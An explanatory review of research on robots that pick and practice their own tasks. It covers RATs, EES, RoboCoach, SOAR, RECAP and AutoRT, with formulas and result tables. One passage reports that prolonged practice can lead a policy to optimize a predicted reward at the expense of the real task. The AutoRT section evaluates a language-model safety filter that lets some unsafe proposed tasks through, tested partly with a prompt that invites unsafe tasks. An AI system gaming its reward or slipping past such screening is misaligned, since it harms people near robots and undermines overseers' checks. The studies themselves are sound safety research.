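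A reconstruction can also leave out something that matters. In *RoboSimStudio* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents took about an hour to rebuild a job in simulation from a phone video. One robot arm held a bar while another wiped a mark off it with a sponge. The researchers varied the sponge's stiffness and the objects' positions, and over 14 rounds of revision the simulated robot went from wiping away none of the mark to wiping away all of it. The real robot then completed the job too, but in one attempt the wiping moved a support for the bar. The simulated support was fixed in place, so varying the sponge's stiffness could not have prepared the robot for this.

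### New tasks or different physics?

OpenAI's algorithm eventually had the company's robot hand practice turning cubes in simulated gravity ranging from about 60% to 140% of normal. Nobody had specified those particular conditions, so the software was arguably proposing tasks.

The argument has some force. In reinforcement learning, the problem a policy solves includes how its actions change the world, so a change in physics can require a different solution. Someone who can walk on carpet may still have to learn to walk on ice. The algorithm also chooses new conditions based on how well the policy is doing, much as a proposer might, and the researchers did not set the final ranges in advance.

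The instruction and the success test never change. The researchers listed every parameter that could vary, so widening the ranges without limit would only have produced more variations on turning the same block or cube. Akkaya and colleagues describe each policy as training on one specific task and learning about its physics.

I find the second argument more convincing.

Automatic domain randomization is a curriculum for a task that people chose. Before training began, they could have written down the goal and every property that would vary, though not the order in which the ranges would grow. Eurekaverse is harder to classify because nobody designed its obstacle courses in advance, yet every course has the same goal of reaching eight points in order. SimFoundry's vision-language model does propose tasks, since each comes with its own goal and test of success.

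## Choosing what to practice next

A language model can always suggest another task, as SimFoundry's did for its cluttered scenes. But almost any practice may help a robot, so improvement alone doesn't show that the tasks were well chosen. A fair test gives a second robot the same amount of practice on tasks picked at random, or spread evenly over a list, and compares the two afterward. Voyager passed such a test easily, but the random curriculum it was compared with often set tasks for which the bot lacked the tools.

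### Four criteria

Suppose a kitchen robot has the following record, with invented numbers.

| Possible task | Attempts so far | Success rate, earlier and recent | Jobs that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin a spoon | 0 | unknown | none |
| Open the microwave | 40 | 50%, 50% | a few |
| Pour rice | 20 | 10%, 30% | a few |
| Grip a plate | 60 | 80%, 85% | nearly all |

A proposer that selects for novelty will pick the spoon because the robot has never tried it. This stops the robot from repeating itself, but it may spend the day practicing skills that nobody needs.

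Intermediate difficulty is a reason to choose the microwave. The robot gets little new information from a task it always or never completes. For a success rate $r$, the variance of the result is $r(1-r)$, which is highest at 50%. In 2017, Florensa, Held and colleagues built a goal generator that also targeted this middle range. But the robot's success rate with the microwave hasn't changed in 40 attempts. If the latch sticks at random, the robot could practice forever without improving, much as Schmidhuber's early controller kept returning to noise.

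Schmidhuber, and later Oudeyer and colleagues, used learning progress as the criterion, which means choosing the task where the success rate is rising fastest. Here the robot would practice pouring rice rather than keep trying a sticking latch that it isn't getting better at opening. But measuring a trend takes many attempts, which are expensive on a real robot.

If the owner mostly wants the table set, the best skill for the robot to practice may be gripping plates. The robot is already good at it, but a small improvement would help with nearly every job. Choosing skills by their usefulness for expected tasks requires some knowledge of what those tasks will be.

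Success rates alone aren't enough to decide what a robot should practice next. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a robot may fail equally often in two situations for different reasons, such as a missing skill, a target out of reach or a dangerous movement. Practice helps only when the skill is missing. The survey therefore recommends weighing the expected learning against the time, resets, wear and risk involved, and asking whether the robot can recover from a failure.

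### How RATs chooses a task

RATs (Robotics Agent Teams), a play system built by Zhang and colleagues, selects tasks for both novelty and intermediate difficulty. It practices in simulation before anyone assigns it a task, and it writes its behavior as code. Its agents run on Gemini 3.1 Pro and form three teams. One proposes tasks, one carries them out and one manages the memory.

The proposer team starts with a language model, which receives the objects in the scene, the name and success record of every stored skill, and the last ten tasks with their results. It suggests several new tasks and lists the objects and skills that each would need. Ordinary code then gives each task $\tau$ the score

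$$\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(o,s)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(o,s)+1}}\right] \times 4r(1-r)$$

The sum runs over the $n$ possible pairs of an object $o$ and a skill $s$ in the task, and $N(o,s)$ is the number of times the robot has tried that pair. The first factor measures novelty. The second measures difficulty, where $r$ is the estimated success rate of the skills involved and the 4 scales the maximum to 1.

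For example, suppose a task has two object-skill pairs, one untried and one tried eight times. The pairs contribute $1/\sqrt{1} = 1$ and $1/\sqrt{9} = 0.33$, and the novelty is their average, 0.67. If $r$ is 0.5, the second factor is 1 and the score stays at 0.67. If $r$ is 0.9, the second factor drops to 0.36 and the score to 0.24.

RATs estimates $r$ for each skill as the lower end of a confidence interval (the Wilson lower bound) instead of the observed success rate, so that one lucky success doesn't make a skill look reliable. A skill for grasping and lifting that had worked in 5 of 12 uses, or 42%, counted as 19%. Using the lower bound also makes RATs favor skills that have mostly worked. For a skill with 12 uses, the second factor is highest when nine of them succeeded.

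RATs lowers the scores of tasks that closely resemble recent failures and can raise the score of a simplified version of a failed task.

Zhang and colleagues print one of these decisions in full. The robot was in front of a white cabinet with a partly open drawer, and the language model suggested five tasks.

| Suggested task | Novelty | Estimated success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the top drawer | 1 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
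| Pull the drawer further open | 1 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Lift the tissue box | 1 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Put the black cloth in the drawer | 1 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Pick up the black cloth | – | – | rejected |

RATs rejected the last task because the simulation setup didn't support it, and chose the tissue box task. The novelty factor didn't affect this choice because it was at its maximum for every remaining task. Six of the previous ten tasks had also involved lifting something straight up, but the robot had never lifted a tissue box, so the combination of object and skill counted as completely new.

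The success estimates were also rough. The 0.05 for the cloth is a default value for tasks with no matching skill. The 0.90 for pulling the drawer open came partly from baseline figures for opening and closing the gripper, which is much easier than opening a drawer. In later tests, opening things was the robot's weakest category, with a success rate of 20%. A better estimate might well have ranked the drawer task first.

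### From a chosen task to a stored skill

In the simulator LIBERO, an agent turns the chosen task into a scene with objects, starting positions and a goal. The system then loads the scene twice with different random settings to check that every object exists, that none overlap badly and that the success test runs. In MolmoSpaces, the robot uses an existing scene.

The execution team then plans the task, checks the plan against a picture of the scene and writes the program. One agent rejects faulty or unsafe code before it runs. After the run, one verifier judges the whole task and another judges each step from the recorded values and from images taken before and after that step. If the attempt fails, a diagnosing agent identifies the first step that went wrong and suggests a repair, so the next attempt can keep the parts that worked. For a persistent problem, such as a difficult grasp, RATs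 can start a separate agent that practices only that movement.

After a success, the memory team extracts general-purpose functions from the program and stores them as experimental skills. A skill becomes "verified" after at least three uses with a success rate of 50% or more, and RATs hides it after ten uses if the rate is 20% or less. A skill can stay verified after its success rate falls below 50%. When the robot chose the tissue box, one verified skill had worked in only 4 of 16 uses.

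The team also records short lessons from failures. Every five tasks, it merges similar skills and may draft a new helper function for a recurring problem. After all four attempts to lift the tissue box failed because the gripper was off center, the team proposed a function that moves the grasp toward the middle of the object. A failed task can still improve the library if the new function works.

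### How much the choice contributes

After 50 rounds of play in LIBERO-PRO, Zhang and colleagues froze the library and tested RATs on 60 tasks it had not practiced, with ten starting positions each. It succeeded 43.8% of the time. CaP-Agent0, the coding agent that also served as a baseline for ASPIRE, succeeded 23.2% of the time with only the ready-made functions. In MolmoSpaces, RATs succeeded 38% of the time and CaP-Agent0 21%.

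These comparisons change two things at once, because RATs has both a library from play and a more elaborate way of carrying out tasks. The researchers therefore tested each executor with no library, with a library from 50 randomly sampled tasks, and with a library from 50 tasks that RATs chose. The table gives average success rates on LIBERO-PRO.

| Executor | No play | Random play | Chosen tasks |
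|---|---|---|---|
| CaP-Agent0 | 23.2% | 24.7% | 32.3% |
| RATs | 36.3% | 38.3% | 44.3% |

The gain from the top left to the bottom right is 21 points. Changing the executor accounts for 12 or 13 of them, depending on which change one counts first, and play accounts for the other 8 or 9, so more than half of the headline gain does not come from practice. Part of the executor's advantage is that it can check its work and try again. To do this, RATs uses the simulator's own success test where there is one, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

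The choice of tasks seems to matter. Random play raised success by at most 2 points, while chosen tasks added another 6 to 8. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference with CaP-Agent0, but it plausibly could with the RATs executor, because the researchers ran only half as many trials. Each figure also appears to come from a single library, and ASPIRE's repeated practice runs showed how much luck can affect a library's contents.

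The benefit also varied across LIBERO-PRO's three groups of tasks: Object, Goal and Spatial. With CaP-Agent0, the library from chosen tasks gave a 49% success rate in the Object group, compared with 24% for random play. In the other two groups, it averaged 24%, compared with 25% for random play. With the RATs executor, the advantage was 10 points in the Object group and 4 in the others. The robot seems to have learned mostly how to handle particular kinds of objects from its chosen tasks.

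This experiment tests the whole proposer, including how well the language model picks reasonable tasks, so it doesn't show whether the scoring formula improves on taking the model's first suggestion.

### Reusing the skills elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues also gave the LIBERO-PRO library to CaP-Agent0 in RoboSuite, a simulator in which RATs had never played. Successes rose from 141 to 172 out of 350, a gain of about 9 percentage points. If the trials are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 16 points. Lifting an object with two arms improved most, from 5 to 17 successes out of 50, even though the robot had practiced with only one arm. Handing an object from one arm to the other went slightly worse, and nut assembly stayed at zero.

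The result on a real robot was less clear. CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 24 of 80 attempts to pick up a cube or put it in a bowl without the library, and in 31 of 80 with it. The difference is again about 9 percentage points, but with so few attempts the 95% interval runs from about −6 to +23 points, so the library may have helped a lot or not at all.

A second real-world test, with skills from MolmoSpaces, gave stronger evidence. Successes at swapping two cubes rose from 0 to 7 out of 30, and at closing a drawer from 2 to 8 out of 30. Together, these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. They show that practiced skills can carry over, but none of the transfer tests included a library from random play, so they don't show that RATs chose the right skills to practice.

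### Practicing for a known job

RATs plays without knowing what people will later ask of it. When the job is known, a robot can practice the skills that limit its performance. A team from MIT and The AI Institute took this approach in 2024 with a method called Estimate, Extrapolate, and Situate (EES). According to MIT EECS's *Helping robots practice skills independently to adapt to unfamiliar environments*, the method estimates how reliable each skill is, predicts how much practice would improve it, and works out how that improvement would affect the whole job.

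Suppose that to sweep up toys, a robot must grasp a brush, carry it to the toys and sweep, with success rates of 90%, 50% and 30%. If the steps are independent, the whole job succeeds 13.5% of the time. Suppose also that practice would raise carrying to 55% or sweeping to 60%. Practicing carrying would then bring the whole job to about 15%, while practicing sweeping would bring it to 27%, so EES would choose sweeping. A rule that favors skills of intermediate difficulty would choose carrying, because the robot currently succeeds at it half the time.

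The researchers tried EES on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm on its back. Spot took about three hours to learn to place a ball and a ring securely on a sloping table, and about two hours to get better at sweeping toys into a bin. A camera system checked each attempt. People had set up low tables, which made objects easier to see, and 3D-printed a handle that Spot could grip more easily.

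MIT EECS reports that earlier methods would probably have needed more than ten hours per task. This estimate covers whole methods, so it doesn't measure how much time the robot saved by choosing which skill to practice. The robot also chose only among skills it already had, for a job that people had set.

### Choosing what people should demonstrate

When practice alone is too slow, a robot can use its failures to decide which demonstrations to request. *RoboCoach* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for long jobs such as making tea. It splits each job into subtasks and assigns each type of movement, such as picking, placing or pressing, to an "expert", a small set of weights added to a shared vision-language-action model.

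To find the weak points, RoboCoach runs the experts in a world model, which here generates video of what the cameras would see if the robot made the planned movements. A second model watches the video and judges whether each subtask is complete. If time runs out, the attempt ends, and RoboCoach records which subtask was unfinished. It repeats each attempt three times and discards the result unless at least two agree. The priority of a subtask $h$ is then

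$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\text{attempts at job } \ell \text{ that first stall at } h}{\text{attempts at job } \ell}$$

where $L$ is the number of jobs. If 60% of attempts at one of three jobs first stall at pulling a lamp cord, and the other jobs never involve it, the cord gets a priority of 0.2. People then record demonstrations of the two subtasks with the highest priorities, and RoboCoach trains only the experts that perform them.

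On a Franka arm, RoboCoach raised the average success rate across three tasks from 13.3% to 75% after three rounds of 50 new human demonstrations each. Spreading the same number of demonstrations evenly over the tasks raised it to 30%. On a two-armed AgileX robot, RoboCoach raised the success rate from 40% to 83.8%, while even coverage reached 47.5%.

After the first round, which included no demonstrations of button pressing, the Franka arm still completed its two-button job in only 3 of 20 attempts. In the second round, RoboCoach requested demonstrations of pressing the green button, and the arm then succeeded in 13 of 20.

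However, RoboCoach again differs from the even-coverage method in two ways. It distributes practice differently, and it trained separate experts instead of updating one set of weights shared by all the movements. Liu and colleagues separated the two factors in simulation, using ten tasks from LIBERO and five from the two-armed simulator RoboTwin, with 300 added demonstrations in each.

| Choice of demonstrations | What the robot updates | LIBERO | RoboTwin |
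|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| Even coverage | shared weights | 67.0% | 59.6% |
| RoboCoach's choice | shared weights | 67.8% | 54.8% |
| Random | separate experts | 68.4% | 55.2% |
| RoboCoach's choice | separate experts | 71.2% | 68.0% |

With shared weights, choosing the demonstrations made almost no difference on LIBERO, and the result on RoboTwin was worse. With separate experts, it beat random choice by 2.8 points on LIBERO, which could easily be chance, and by 12.8 on RoboTwin, which is less likely to be. This may be because training shared weights on a few subtasks damages performance on the others, while a separate expert can improve without affecting the rest. Choosing demonstrations well may therefore help little unless the robot can learn from them without forgetting other subtasks.

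Even the RoboTwin result depends on one random draw of six subtasks. Nearly half of RoboCoach's advantage over random choice came from a single job, putting bottles in a bin, and the random draw happened to include no part of it. Several draws would better show what random choice usually achieves.

The world model predicts fairly well how often a job will succeed. Across 22 jobs in simulation and on real robots, imagined and actual success rates had a rank correlation of 0.84. The model is less reliable when something hides the object or contact happens out of the camera's view. Running each attempt three times doesn't solve this, because the model may make the same mistake every time. The experiments also don't compare imagined failures with a simple record of where the real robot got stuck, and such a record might have led to the same requests.

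EmbodiRSI, by Lang and colleagues, rebuilds the robot's workplace in simulation and collects corrections and demonstrations there for whatever the policy currently does badly. Han and colleagues report that its success rate in simulation was 79.9%, compared with 59.3% when the data collection plan was fixed in advance. Both versions kept 400 recordings per subtask, so the gain doesn't come from more training data. But Han and colleagues caution that the same number of recordings doesn't necessarily take the same effort to collect. A system that concentrates on its weaknesses may go through many more failed attempts for each recording it keeps.

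A related system, F4R, recreates each failure of a real robot in simulation and has the robot practice there. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* reports that, on four real tasks under unfamiliar conditions, F4R scored 18.75 points higher than a method that imitated targeted demonstrations with the same budget. That method also focused on chosen weaknesses, so the gain probably comes more from how F4R practices than from what it chooses to practice.

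RATs, EES and RoboCoach all choose new tasks or skills as the robot's record changes, but the rule for choosing stays the same. That fixed rule will matter in deciding whether the improver itself gets better.

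## Autonomous practice on physical robots

In simulation, a system such as RATs can reload the scene after every attempt. On a physical robot, someone or something has to put the objects back, and the robot must judge success from its sensors. Attempts also run in real time, so an arm that records 3.5 steps a second needs a full day to collect 300,000.

Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024), in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, kept simplifying their task because of these problems. They first considered folding laundry, but clothes can start in so many positions that neither resets nor fair tests were practical. They switched to folding a single sock, but correct folds were hard to recognize. A rule based on the sock's shape and area had error rates of around 20%, and a classifier trained on about 900 attempts was wrong about 15% of the time.

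Next they had the robot hang an oven mitt on a hook, because a camera can easily check whether it succeeded. Over several hundred attempts in a day, the same policy succeeded less and less often, but its success rate recovered after the mitt was left unused for several hours. The researchers suspect that constant handling bent the mitt out of shape. The mitt also got stuck under the hook or fell out of reach about once every 100 attempts, until they tied a string to it so that the robot could pull it back.

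One such failure in 100 attempts is enough to prevent unattended practice. If an attempt and its reset take 30 seconds, the robot needs help every 50 minutes on average. Its chance of getting through an eight-hour night without help is less than 1 in 10,000. Force and workspace limits can prevent some damage, but a person still has to put back a dropped object.

Mirchandani and colleagues finally settled on rigid objects: a roll of tape and a plastic nut. *Physical AI* points out that autonomous collection replaces some of the work of steering robots with preparing the environment, checking results and controlling risk. It recommends monitoring for faults such as frozen sensors and failed resets, so that a robot doesn't keep recording useless data.

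### Learning to undo the task

A robot can do many of its own resets if it also learns to undo the task. *Self-Improving Robots* (Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) presents MEDAL++, a system that trains two policies. In one task, the forward policy hangs a cloth on a hook, and the backward policy takes it off and drops it on the platform. The policies take turns, each running for a fixed number of steps.

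Before practice begins, a person records 50 demonstrations of doing the task and 50 of undoing it. MEDAL++ also derives its reward from these recordings. A classifier $C$ learns to distinguish the final images of the task demonstrations from images of the robot's own practice. The forward policy then receives the reward

$$-\log(1 - C(s))$$

which rises as the current image $s$ looks more like a finished task. The backward policy has its own classifier, whose targets include the earlier moments of the task demonstrations. It therefore learns to return the scene to situations that the person passed through, which are useful places to start the next attempt. Both classifiers keep training on the robot's latest images, which makes them harder to fool than a fixed one.

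Sharma and colleagues trained a real robot arm for 10 to 30 hours on each task. After the first half-hour, a person reset the scene only about once an hour. The table compares the resulting policy with one that only copied the 50 forward demonstrations, over 50 trials each.

| Task | Copying demonstrations | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cube, familiar positions | 85% | 100% |
| Grasping a cube, new positions | 8% | 82% |
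| Hanging a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Covering a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Inserting a soft peg | 4% | 52% |

The copying policy sometimes missed the cloth and carried on to the hook without it. After practice, the robot learned to retry the grasp. These are large gains, but the experiment doesn't show whether recording more demonstrations would have achieved as much. The hourly resets remained useful because the robot could keep returning to the same state and stop gathering varied experience, even when it wasn't physically stuck.

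### SOAR

A robot with several tasks in one scene can often continue from wherever its last attempt ended. *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2024) describes SOAR, which used this idea on five small robot arms. For each scene, a person chooses the objects and writes a list of tasks, mostly in pairs such as putting a block in a bowl and taking it out. If the arm fails, SOAR picks another task that suits the new situation.

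To do this, GPT-4 turns each task into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the green block is in the bowl. CogVLM, a vision-language model, answers it from a camera image. If the block is outside the bowl, putting it in is feasible. Among the feasible tasks, SOAR picks the task $\tau$ with the highest value of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(N+1)}{n(\tau)+1}}$$

where $n(\tau)$ is the number of attempts at that task and $N$ is the total for all feasible tasks. Since $N$ is the same for every candidate, SOAR always picks the task it has tried least. The rule ignores both difficulty and progress.

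Zhou and colleagues' system only reorders a list of tasks that a person wrote, although they call this task proposal. When CogVLM had to invent tasks, it might suggest opening a microwave that the arm couldn't reach. An earlier system, AutoRT, let models invent tasks for real robots, but only to collect data.

In SOAR, an image-editing model called SuSIE uses the instruction and the current camera image to generate a picture of the scene a little further into the task. The policy that moves the arm receives this picture as a subgoal instead of the instruction, and has 20 steps, or four seconds, to make the real scene match it. SuSIE then generates the next subgoal. After five subgoals, CogVLM classifies the task as a success or failure from the final image.

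On 546 attempts that the researchers labeled by hand, CogVLM recognized every success, but 37% of the attempts it marked as successful had failed. SOAR can tolerate many such mistakes because it uses a later image from the same recording as the goal and trains the policy on the actions that led there. If the block landed beside the bowl, the recording is still a correct example of how to put a block beside a bowl.

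The robot arms collected 30,582 attempts over several weeks, and CogVLM classified about 10,000 of them as successful. Plexiglass barriers kept objects from falling off the tables overnight. Motor failures were common, so software restarted the affected arm and discarded the attempt.

The main experiment used about 120 robot hours of practice in ten scenes. Training a separate policy for each scene raised average success from 28% to 57%. In three scenes, the researchers also tested a policy trained on data from all ten. It succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 58% for the single-scene policies and 33% before practice, so experience from one scene seems to have helped in others.

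A policy that took instructions directly as text never succeeded in those three scenes before practice. It reached 32% success with data from one scene and 28% with data from all ten. This comparison supports the use of image subgoals. SOAR mainly made existing skills work with new objects and surroundings, and Zhou and colleagues leave learning entirely new skills for later work.

### A reward from predicted steps to completion

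Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, left the choice of tasks to people and had the robots derive their own reward. They trained PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on human demonstrations in two ways. It learned to copy the person's actions and to predict how many steps remained until the goal. If $d(o,g)$ is the expected number of steps from camera image $o$ to goal $g$, the reward is

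$$r_t = d(o_t,g) - d(o_{t+1},g)$$

If a robot is about to insert a peg and the predicted number of steps remaining falls from 40 to 38, the reward is 2. If the robot then drops the peg and the prediction jumps to 60, the reward is −22. An attempt counts as successful when the prediction becomes very small. A frozen copy of the model makes these predictions, so they don't change as the policy trains.

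The main test on real robots used LanguageTable, in which an arm pushes colored blocks around a table. Software selected the instructions, calculated the rewards and detected success. One person supervised three or four robots, resetting a table only when a block fell off or nobody had shuffled the blocks for five minutes. Each experiment lasted about 20 hours.

Policies trained on 20% and 80% of the human demonstrations both succeeded 62–63% of the time. Practice raised both to 87–88%, although it added only about 3% as many episodes as the full set of demonstrations for this type of task contains. LanguageTable is unusually convenient for practice, though, because almost any arrangement of blocks can serve as the start of the next attempt.

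In another test, the researchers replaced the blocks with a fake banana, which did not appear in the demonstrations. Pushing it in the wrong place makes it spin. After eight hours of practice on two robots, the success rate rose from 63% to 85%, and the policy had learned to push the banana at its middle or tips.

Practicing for too long can make a policy worse. Ghasemipour and colleagues suspect that the policy starts to optimize the predicted reward at the expense of the real task. They need a better way to decide when to stop the practice.

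### Practice or more demonstrations?

Mirchandani and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about human data. They trained a policy on a few human demonstrations, let it practice, and kept only its successful attempts. Then they trained a new policy from scratch on equal parts demonstration and practice data. For comparison, they trained another policy on more demonstrations and no practice data.

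The study included over 100 hours of autonomous data collection. The table shows the results with the largest batch of practice data for each task. The numbers in parentheses are human demonstrations.

| Task | Few demonstrations | Few demonstrations and practice | More demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging tape, real | 44% (20) | 46% | 80% (50) |
| Putting a nut on a peg, real | 44% (50) | 64% | 53% (100) |
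| Square nut on a peg, simulated | 15.5% (10) | 16% | 44.5% (50) |
| Soup can in a basket, simulated | 16.5% (2) | 45.5% | 54.5% (5) |
| Book in a caddy, simulated | 40.5% (2) | 33% | 51.5% (5) |
| Stacking bowls, simulated | 50.5% (2) | 54% | 83% (5) |
| Mug on a plate, simulated | 58% (2) | 82.5% | 79% (5) |

Adding demonstrations raised success more than autonomous practice did on five of the seven tasks, and the results on the other two could be due to chance. For hanging tape, 30 extra demonstrations raised success by 36 percentage points, while 40 successful practice attempts raised it by 11 and 320 raised it by only 2.

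On both real tasks, success rose after the first round of practice and fell after the second. In simulation, however, success with the soup can rose from 16.5% to 78% over three rounds, above the 54.5% reached with five demonstrations.

A likely reason for the weak results is that a policy succeeds mostly in situations it already handles. Collecting more practice successes near the starting positions of failed attempts didn't solve this. Human demonstrations from those positions helped more than the same number from random positions. This supports RoboCoach's approach of requesting demonstrations where the robot struggles.

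The researchers also took a policy trained on 50 demonstrations and had it practice with a different roll of tape. Adding 50 successful attempts to the training data raised its success rate with that roll from 27% to 51%, without reducing success with the original. This result is more encouraging for robots that seek out new situations because it suggests that practice is more useful when it extends what the demonstrations covered, although someone still has to provide the new object.

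Mirchandani and colleagues divide human effort into supervision, such as recording demonstrations, and preparing the environment, such as building resets and success detectors. They argue that autonomous practice reduces supervision only by keeping the effort of preparing the environment high. But their graph of total effort is conceptual and not based on measured hours, so their evidence about success rates is stronger than their evidence about effort.

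The disagreement with Ghasemipour and colleagues probably has several causes. Mirchandani and colleagues began with very few demonstrations, when each additional one can help a lot, whereas Ghasemipour and colleagues had so many that adding more no longer helped. Their method also started from a pretrained model and used reinforcement learning, which can learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones. Learning from failures doesn't explain the difference by itself, because Mirchandani and colleagues also tried a form of reinforcement learning that used failures, and it did no better than copying successes. Pretraining mattered in simulation, where practice was less effective when the reward came from a model that hadn't been trained jointly on images and text.

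### Fleets that learn from their work

Newer systems apply reinforcement learning to large pretrained policies and longer tasks. $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a training method from the company Physical Intelligence. Robots attempt a task, people label each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator can take over to correct mistakes. A second model learns to predict the remaining time to success, much as PaLI did.

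RECAP uses these predictions to calculate each action's advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than expected. It labels actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold as positive and the others as negative, then trains the policy on both. When the robot is working, RECAP prompts the policy for positive actions. The policy can therefore learn from bad attempts without being trained to repeat them.

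Compared with a policy fine-tuned only on demonstrations, RECAP more than doubled the number of successful espressos and folded laundry items per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each, with no corrections, raised output by 50%. Each round of box assembly used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections. Output fell after the first round but reached twice its starting level after the second.

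Practice could also remove a particular mistake. The policy had often folded one test shirt with the collar facing the wrong way, but after two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues say RECAP is not fully autonomous, because people still label results, intervene and reset the scene.

RECAP trains a policy for each task in separate rounds of data collection and learning. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a single policy on eight tasks and updated it while 16 two-armed robots were using it. The tasks included restocking groceries, making tea and mixing cocktails, and some took three to five minutes. The robots got a reward of 1 for success and nothing otherwise.

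With such rare rewards, a method that predicts only an action's average result may miss an action that usually fails but sometimes works very well. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their model to predict the range of likely results. The shared policy, whose training data also included human interventions, reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of real-world practice, and improved most on the long tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends shared learning to as many as 96 robots and uses no additional expert demonstrations or corrections.

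A fleet can encounter more objects and rare failures in a day than a single robot can, but it doesn't necessarily choose what to learn. People assigned all the tasks in RECAP and Learning while Deploying. Han and colleagues describe both as ways to improve policies from experience and contrast them with ENPIRE, which lets agents revise the programs used to develop a policy.

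## Screening proposed tasks for safety

In RECAP, SOAR and most other projects with physical robots, people chose the tasks, so someone had thought about each one before a robot tried it. When a language model proposes the tasks, a robot may try one that no person has read. Such a task can be dangerous even if it passes every validity check. RATs practices in a simulator, where a dangerous task wastes only computing time, but a physical robot in an office could move its gripper toward a pair of scissors next to someone's hand.

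### How AutoRT finds its tasks

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system that sent robots around office buildings to find their own tasks. Each robot had a wheeled base, one arm and a camera on its head. It drove to a spot where it was likely to find objects. A vision-language model then described the view and named five objects in it. A language model received this description and a list of rules, and proposed several tasks.

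AutoRT could carry out a task using a scripted program, a vision-language-action model called RT-2, or a person steering the arm remotely. The scripted program could only pick things up, while RT-2 could also open drawers or move one object next to another. For each attempt, AutoRT chose one of the three at random, with odds that depended mainly on how many robots each person was supervising, and adapted the prompt for proposing tasks to that choice. The prompt for human operators specified creative, dexterous tasks and excluded simple picking and placing.

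The language model then reviewed its own proposals. A second prompt repeated the rules and summarized what each controller could do. The model had to assign each task to a controller or reject it with a reason. In the prompt's worked examples, peeling a banana is rejected because it takes two arms, and picking up a shadow is rejected because a shadow isn't a real object. AutoRT chose at random among the accepted tasks.

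Ahn and colleagues call the rules a robot constitution, after Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles.

| Kind of rule | Examples |
|---|---|
| Foundational | Don't injure a human being |
| Safety | No tasks involving people or animals; no sharp or electrical objects |
| Embodiment | Lift nothing heavier than a book; no tasks that need two arms |
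| Guidance | Follow the user's command, such as collecting gardening tasks |

The foundational rules adapt Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Ahn and colleagues dropped the duty to prevent harm to people because their robots could do little. They also ranked protecting the robot above obeying people, because people were likely to request tasks that would damage it.

Over seven months, 53 robots in four buildings made about 77,000 attempts at more than 6,650 different instructions, with over 20 running at the busiest times.

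| Controller | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted picking | 73,293 | 21% |
| Human operator | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% |

Operators checked each task before demonstrating it. In the other 96% of attempts, nobody had to approve the task in advance, but each person watched three to five robots, or up to eight if the robots stayed in one place. Unless a barrier enclosed the robots, someone had to keep them all in sight. People also removed objects that a robot couldn't handle safely.

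The instructions were somewhat more varied than those in three earlier datasets with hand-designed tasks. The average distance between the vectors of two instructions was 1.10 or 1.14, depending on which model described the scenes, compared with 0.99 to 1.07 for the earlier sets. The camera images also varied more than those in the data for RT-1, the earlier robot model. Some of this variety came from people, who scattered objects around the buildings and swapped them every day. The movements varied much less than the instructions because scripted picking made up 95% of the attempts. Further training on the data raised RT-1's successes at picking things up from different heights from 0 to 3 out of 24, and at wiping from 1 to 3 out of 10, but these trials are too few to show much.

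### What the rules changed

In a sample of 64 scenes, the language model proposed 259 tasks, of which people judged 31 unsafe or infeasible. The filter rejected 17 of these 31 but also 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks, so the share of acceptable tasks rose only from 88% to 93%. All 14 bad tasks that got through were meant for human operators, who refused them. Ahn and colleagues attribute these bad tasks to the demand for variety in the operators' prompt. If so, asking a model for novel tasks can make them less safe.

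For a harder test, the researchers set up five scenes with lifelike toy animals, sharp objects and people. They compared three proposal prompts: one that included the constitution, one that had no rules, and one that invited unsafe tasks and gave examples such as walking into a person. The table shows the share of the remaining tasks that were safe and feasible.

| Proposal prompt | No filter | Filter without rules | Filter with rules |
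|---|---|---|---|
| Invites unsafe tasks | 27% | 26% | 87% |
| No rules | 18% | 15% | 57% |
| With rules | 70% | 67% | 83% |

Without rules, the filter achieved nothing. With rules, it caught 34 of the 36 bad tasks from the prompt that invited them, but only 10 of the 15 from the prompt that already contained the constitution. This is probably because a proposer with rules avoids obvious violations, leaving bad tasks whose danger the model missed when proposing them and often misses again as the verifier. The samples are small, though. The filter also rejected 10 of the 35 good tasks from the prompt containing the constitution.

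### Constitutions generated from data

AutoRT's rules are short because they ban whole classes of objects. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated more detailed rules automatically. They use the term semantic safety for common-sense constraints too numerous to list in full, such as keeping soft toys off a hot stove or not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy.

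Their method starts with an ordinary picture taken by a robot or a person wearing a camera. A vision-language model proposes a change that would introduce a hazard, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and an image generator edits the picture. The vision-language model then generates situations that fit the new picture, with desirable and undesirable instructions for each. For example, grasping the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a butler clearing a dining table. The model also generates rules against the bad outcomes, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

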